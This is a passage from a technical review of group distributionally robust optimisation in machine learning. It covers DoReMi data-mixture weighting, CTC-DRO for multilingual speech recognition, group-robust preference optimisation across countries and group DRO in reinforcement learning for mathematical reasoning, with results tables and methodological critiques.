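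The proxies themselves did much worse. At 280 million parameters, the model trained directly with group DRO had a slightly lower worst-domain loss than ERM (2.33 compared with 2.39). At 1 billion, it was worse than ERM in every domain, and its worst-domain loss was 2.11 compared with 1.94. The proportions from that proxy were still useful, since an ordinary model of the same size trained on them reached 1.92.

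Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference between weighting the loss and resampling the data. The proxy samples all 22 domains equally often, so only 4.5% of its examples come from Pile-CC, even when that domain carries 60% of the weight. The large model draws 61% of its examples from Pile-CC and trains on a much greater variety of text from that domain.

### Whether the proportions transfer

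The original experiments show that proportions from a small model can improve a model about thirty times its size, and that the proportions depend on the proxy model as well as the data. The 1-billion-parameter proxy gave the most extra weight to a collection of web text other than Pile-CC, and its proportions worked less well for the large model than those of the 280-million-parameter proxy.

The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simpler choices. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same share, and proportional sampling, which is common in large-scale training, gives each domain a share that matches its number of tokens. Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with uniform sampling on a second dataset, GLaM, which has eight domains. After one round, accuracy was about the same as with uniform proportions. After a second round, which used the new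 proportions for the reference model, accuracy matched that of proportions tuned directly on the test tasks. On the Pile, their main comparison was only with the default proportions, so part of the gain there may be due to poor defaults.

The starting proportions can matter a lot. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) tested three versions of DoReMi at six amounts of computation. The versions are named OLMo (an open language model), proportional and uniform, apparently after the mixture given to the reference model. The table shows the loss on five tests at the largest amount of computation.

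| Version of DoReMi | Science questions (ARC) | Translation (Flores) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1.48 | 2.48 | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Proportional | 1.48 | 2.54 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Uniform | 1.96 | 6.02 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 1.77 |

Even with fifty times as much computation, the uniform version had a higher loss on every test than the OLMo version with the smallest amount. This is plausible because a reference model that has trained heavily on a small domain has a low loss there, so the proxy's excess loss in that domain is high and the domain gets still more weight. DoReMi can improve a mixture, but someone has to choose a reasonable one to start from.

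Researchers who propose rival methods have also trained models on DoReMi's proportions. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that its own mixtures gave higher average accuracy than simple rules and earlier methods. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) compared several methods by training 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens. It reports that DoReMi's weights fluctuated strongly during training and took more than 87 times as much computation to find as its own method's. For the Pile, its method gave 59% to Pile-CC and 31% to Wikipedia, while DoReMi gave them 61% and 7%.

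Both papers benefit from showing that DoReMi can be beaten. They also compare mixtures by average accuracy over a set of tasks, so they don't test whether DoReMi's proportions help the worst domain.

### Speech recognition in several languages

Group DRO has a clearer purpose in multilingual speech recognition, where the groups are languages and some have far higher error rates than others. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found in *CTC-DRO* that standard group DRO often increased the error rate of the worst-performing language. They also cite a 2022 study by Gao and others that reported negative results with DRO in speech recognition.

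The first problem with speech models is that a common loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is usually higher for longer recordings. For each short slice of a recording, the model gives a probability to every character and to a blank. Many sequences of characters and blanks stand for the same transcript, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability. If we count only one sequence and the model gives each correct symbol a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 1 for a recording of 100 slices and about 10 for one of 1,000, although the model is equally good on both.

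Many of the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages with the fewest errors. Dividing the loss by the length of the recording or transcript wasn't enough. Languages also differ in recording quality and other properties, which change the lowest loss a model can reach. Bartelds and colleagues considered subtracting a baseline, as Oren and colleagues had done, but knew of no simple, reliable model for estimating one for speech.

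They changed the algorithm in two ways instead. First, each batch contains recordings from only one language with a total length of about 50 seconds, and the group weights depend on the summed loss of the batch. Second, a language's weight grows more slowly once it is already large:

$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta_q L_{h}/(q_{h}+\alpha)}}$$

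Here $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the level of CVaR. If two languages had fixed losses of 3 and 2, ordinary group DRO would eventually give all the weight to the first. With the new rule, the weights settle where $L_g/(q_g+\alpha)$ is the same for both, which is at 0.62 and 0.38 for $\alpha = 0.1$, and 0.80 and 0.20 for $\alpha = 1$. A language with a high unavoidable loss still gets extra weight permanently, but the others continue to influence training.

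Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two speech models, MMS and XLS-R, each already trained on more than 400,000 hours of recordings. They chose five sets of six languages, with one hour of training data per language. The table shows the character error rate of the worst-performing language in each set, in per cent. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%.

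| Language set | MMS, ERM | MMS, group DRO | MMS, CTC-DRO | XLS-R, ERM | XLS-R, group DRO | XLS-R, CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 |

The worst language's error rate, averaged over the ten comparisons, was 57.0% with ERM, 55.4% with group DRO and 43.9% with CTC-DRO. Every language had the same amount of data, so ERM was already equivalent to training on rebalanced data, and CTC-DRO's advantage can't come from equalising group sizes.

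In four further comparisons, Bartelds and colleagues used all the available data for sets 1 and 2, so some languages had more data than others. CTC-DRO again had the lowest worst-language error in each comparison. Its largest gain was on set 2 with XLS-R, where it lowered the worst-language error from 97.2% to 51.4%. Across all fourteen comparisons, ordinary group DRO raised the worst-language error in seven and the average error in every one, while CTC-DRO lowered the average error in all but one.

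Both changes were necessary on set 5, where either one alone did worse than ordinary group DRO. Without the slower weight updates, the worst-language error rate was 102.1% for MMS and 194.2% for XLS-R. Without the batches of equal length, it was 84.6% for MMS and 115.2% for XLS-R. With 18 languages and equal amounts of data, the gain over ERM was smaller, a relative reduction of about 9% in the worst language's error rate for both models.

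These are the developers' own results, and the comparison favours their method a little. They chose the DRO models by the improvement in the worst language on validation data, but the ERM models by overall validation loss. Each test set contains only ten minutes of speech per language. Still, CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all fourteen comparisons, and the largest gains were stable when they repeated the experiments on sets 1 and 3 with different random seeds. Training made 40 passes through the data, so the argument about seeing each example only once doesn't apply here. Selecting models on validation data probably served as a form of early stopping.

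### Preferences of different countries

After pretraining, developers often adjust a language model to people's preferences, using pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to this stage. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the losses they use depend on

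$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this stage. The value of $h$ is positive if training has favoured the preferred answer. One of the losses, identity preference optimisation (IPO), is $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where a smaller $\beta$ allows the model to move further from the copy.

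All groups start with the same loss because $h$ is zero for every pair before training, but the lowest loss each group can reach may differ. If half of a group prefers one answer and half prefers the other, no model can lower the group's IPO loss on that question below its starting value. Group DRO could then keep raising the weight of the group whose members disagree most.

In their experiment on real data, Ramesh and colleagues avoided such disagreement by naming the respondents' country in each prompt, so the model could learn a different answer for each country. They used multiple-choice survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was always the country's most popular choice, and the rejected one was a random alternative. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and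 averaged the results over five runs.

Group DRO with the IPO loss had a lower worst-country loss than ordinary IPO, and a higher worst-country accuracy at ranking the preferred answer above the other. It did this by giving more weight to two countries where the model had done badly from the start. These were Egypt and Japan, if the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries. Both have more data than the average country, so giving every country equal weight would have reduced their influence.

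However, Ramesh and colleagues tested equal weighting only on artificial data, with 300 preference pairs and two groups. Group DRO had a lower worst-group loss than equal weighting, but the difference was smaller when the groups differed only in size. They acknowledge that group DRO offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and difficult.

### Mathematical reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also improve a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In January 2026, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues added group DRO to this kind of training in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They sort problems into ten groups by difficulty, based on how often at least one of the model's eight most recent answers to a problem was correct. Problems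 move between groups as the model improves.

They tested two methods separately. One gives more weight to problems from groups with a high loss. The other uses more answers per problem for some groups than for others, while keeping the average at four. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 14,100 problems and compared both methods with group relative policy optimisation, a standard method in which "group" means the set of answers to a single problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

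| Model size | Standard method | Reweighted problems | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains of about 10% reported in the abstract are relative to the baseline, and amount to between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points. All of them are gains in overall performance, not worst-group performance. They may be overstated, because Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint.

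Worst-group accuracy wouldn't be a useful measure for these groups anyway, because it would stay low however much the model improved. The lowest group is defined as the problems that the model almost never solves, so a problem leaves the group once the model starts to solve it.

The weights didn't concentrate on that group either. They shifted mainly to problems for which at least one of eight answers was usually correct. This makes sense because the standard method scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem. If all of them are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns little from them. The group losses are based on these relative scores, so a high loss doesn't necessarily mean a low success rate.

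The second method reduces noise in the gradients. If two equally common groups have gradient variances of 1 and 9 per answer, and the budget is an average of four answers per group, the average variance is lowest when the groups get 2 and 6 answers, in proportion to the square roots of their variances. It is then 1.00, compared with 1.25 when both get four. This can make training more efficient, but its aim is different from minimising the worst group's loss.

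Panaganti and colleagues do report worst-group accuracy in what they call a toy study, an additional experiment on a set of competition problems called MATH. Single-answer accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with the standard method, 37.7% with an existing form of group DRO and 39.6% with their own method.
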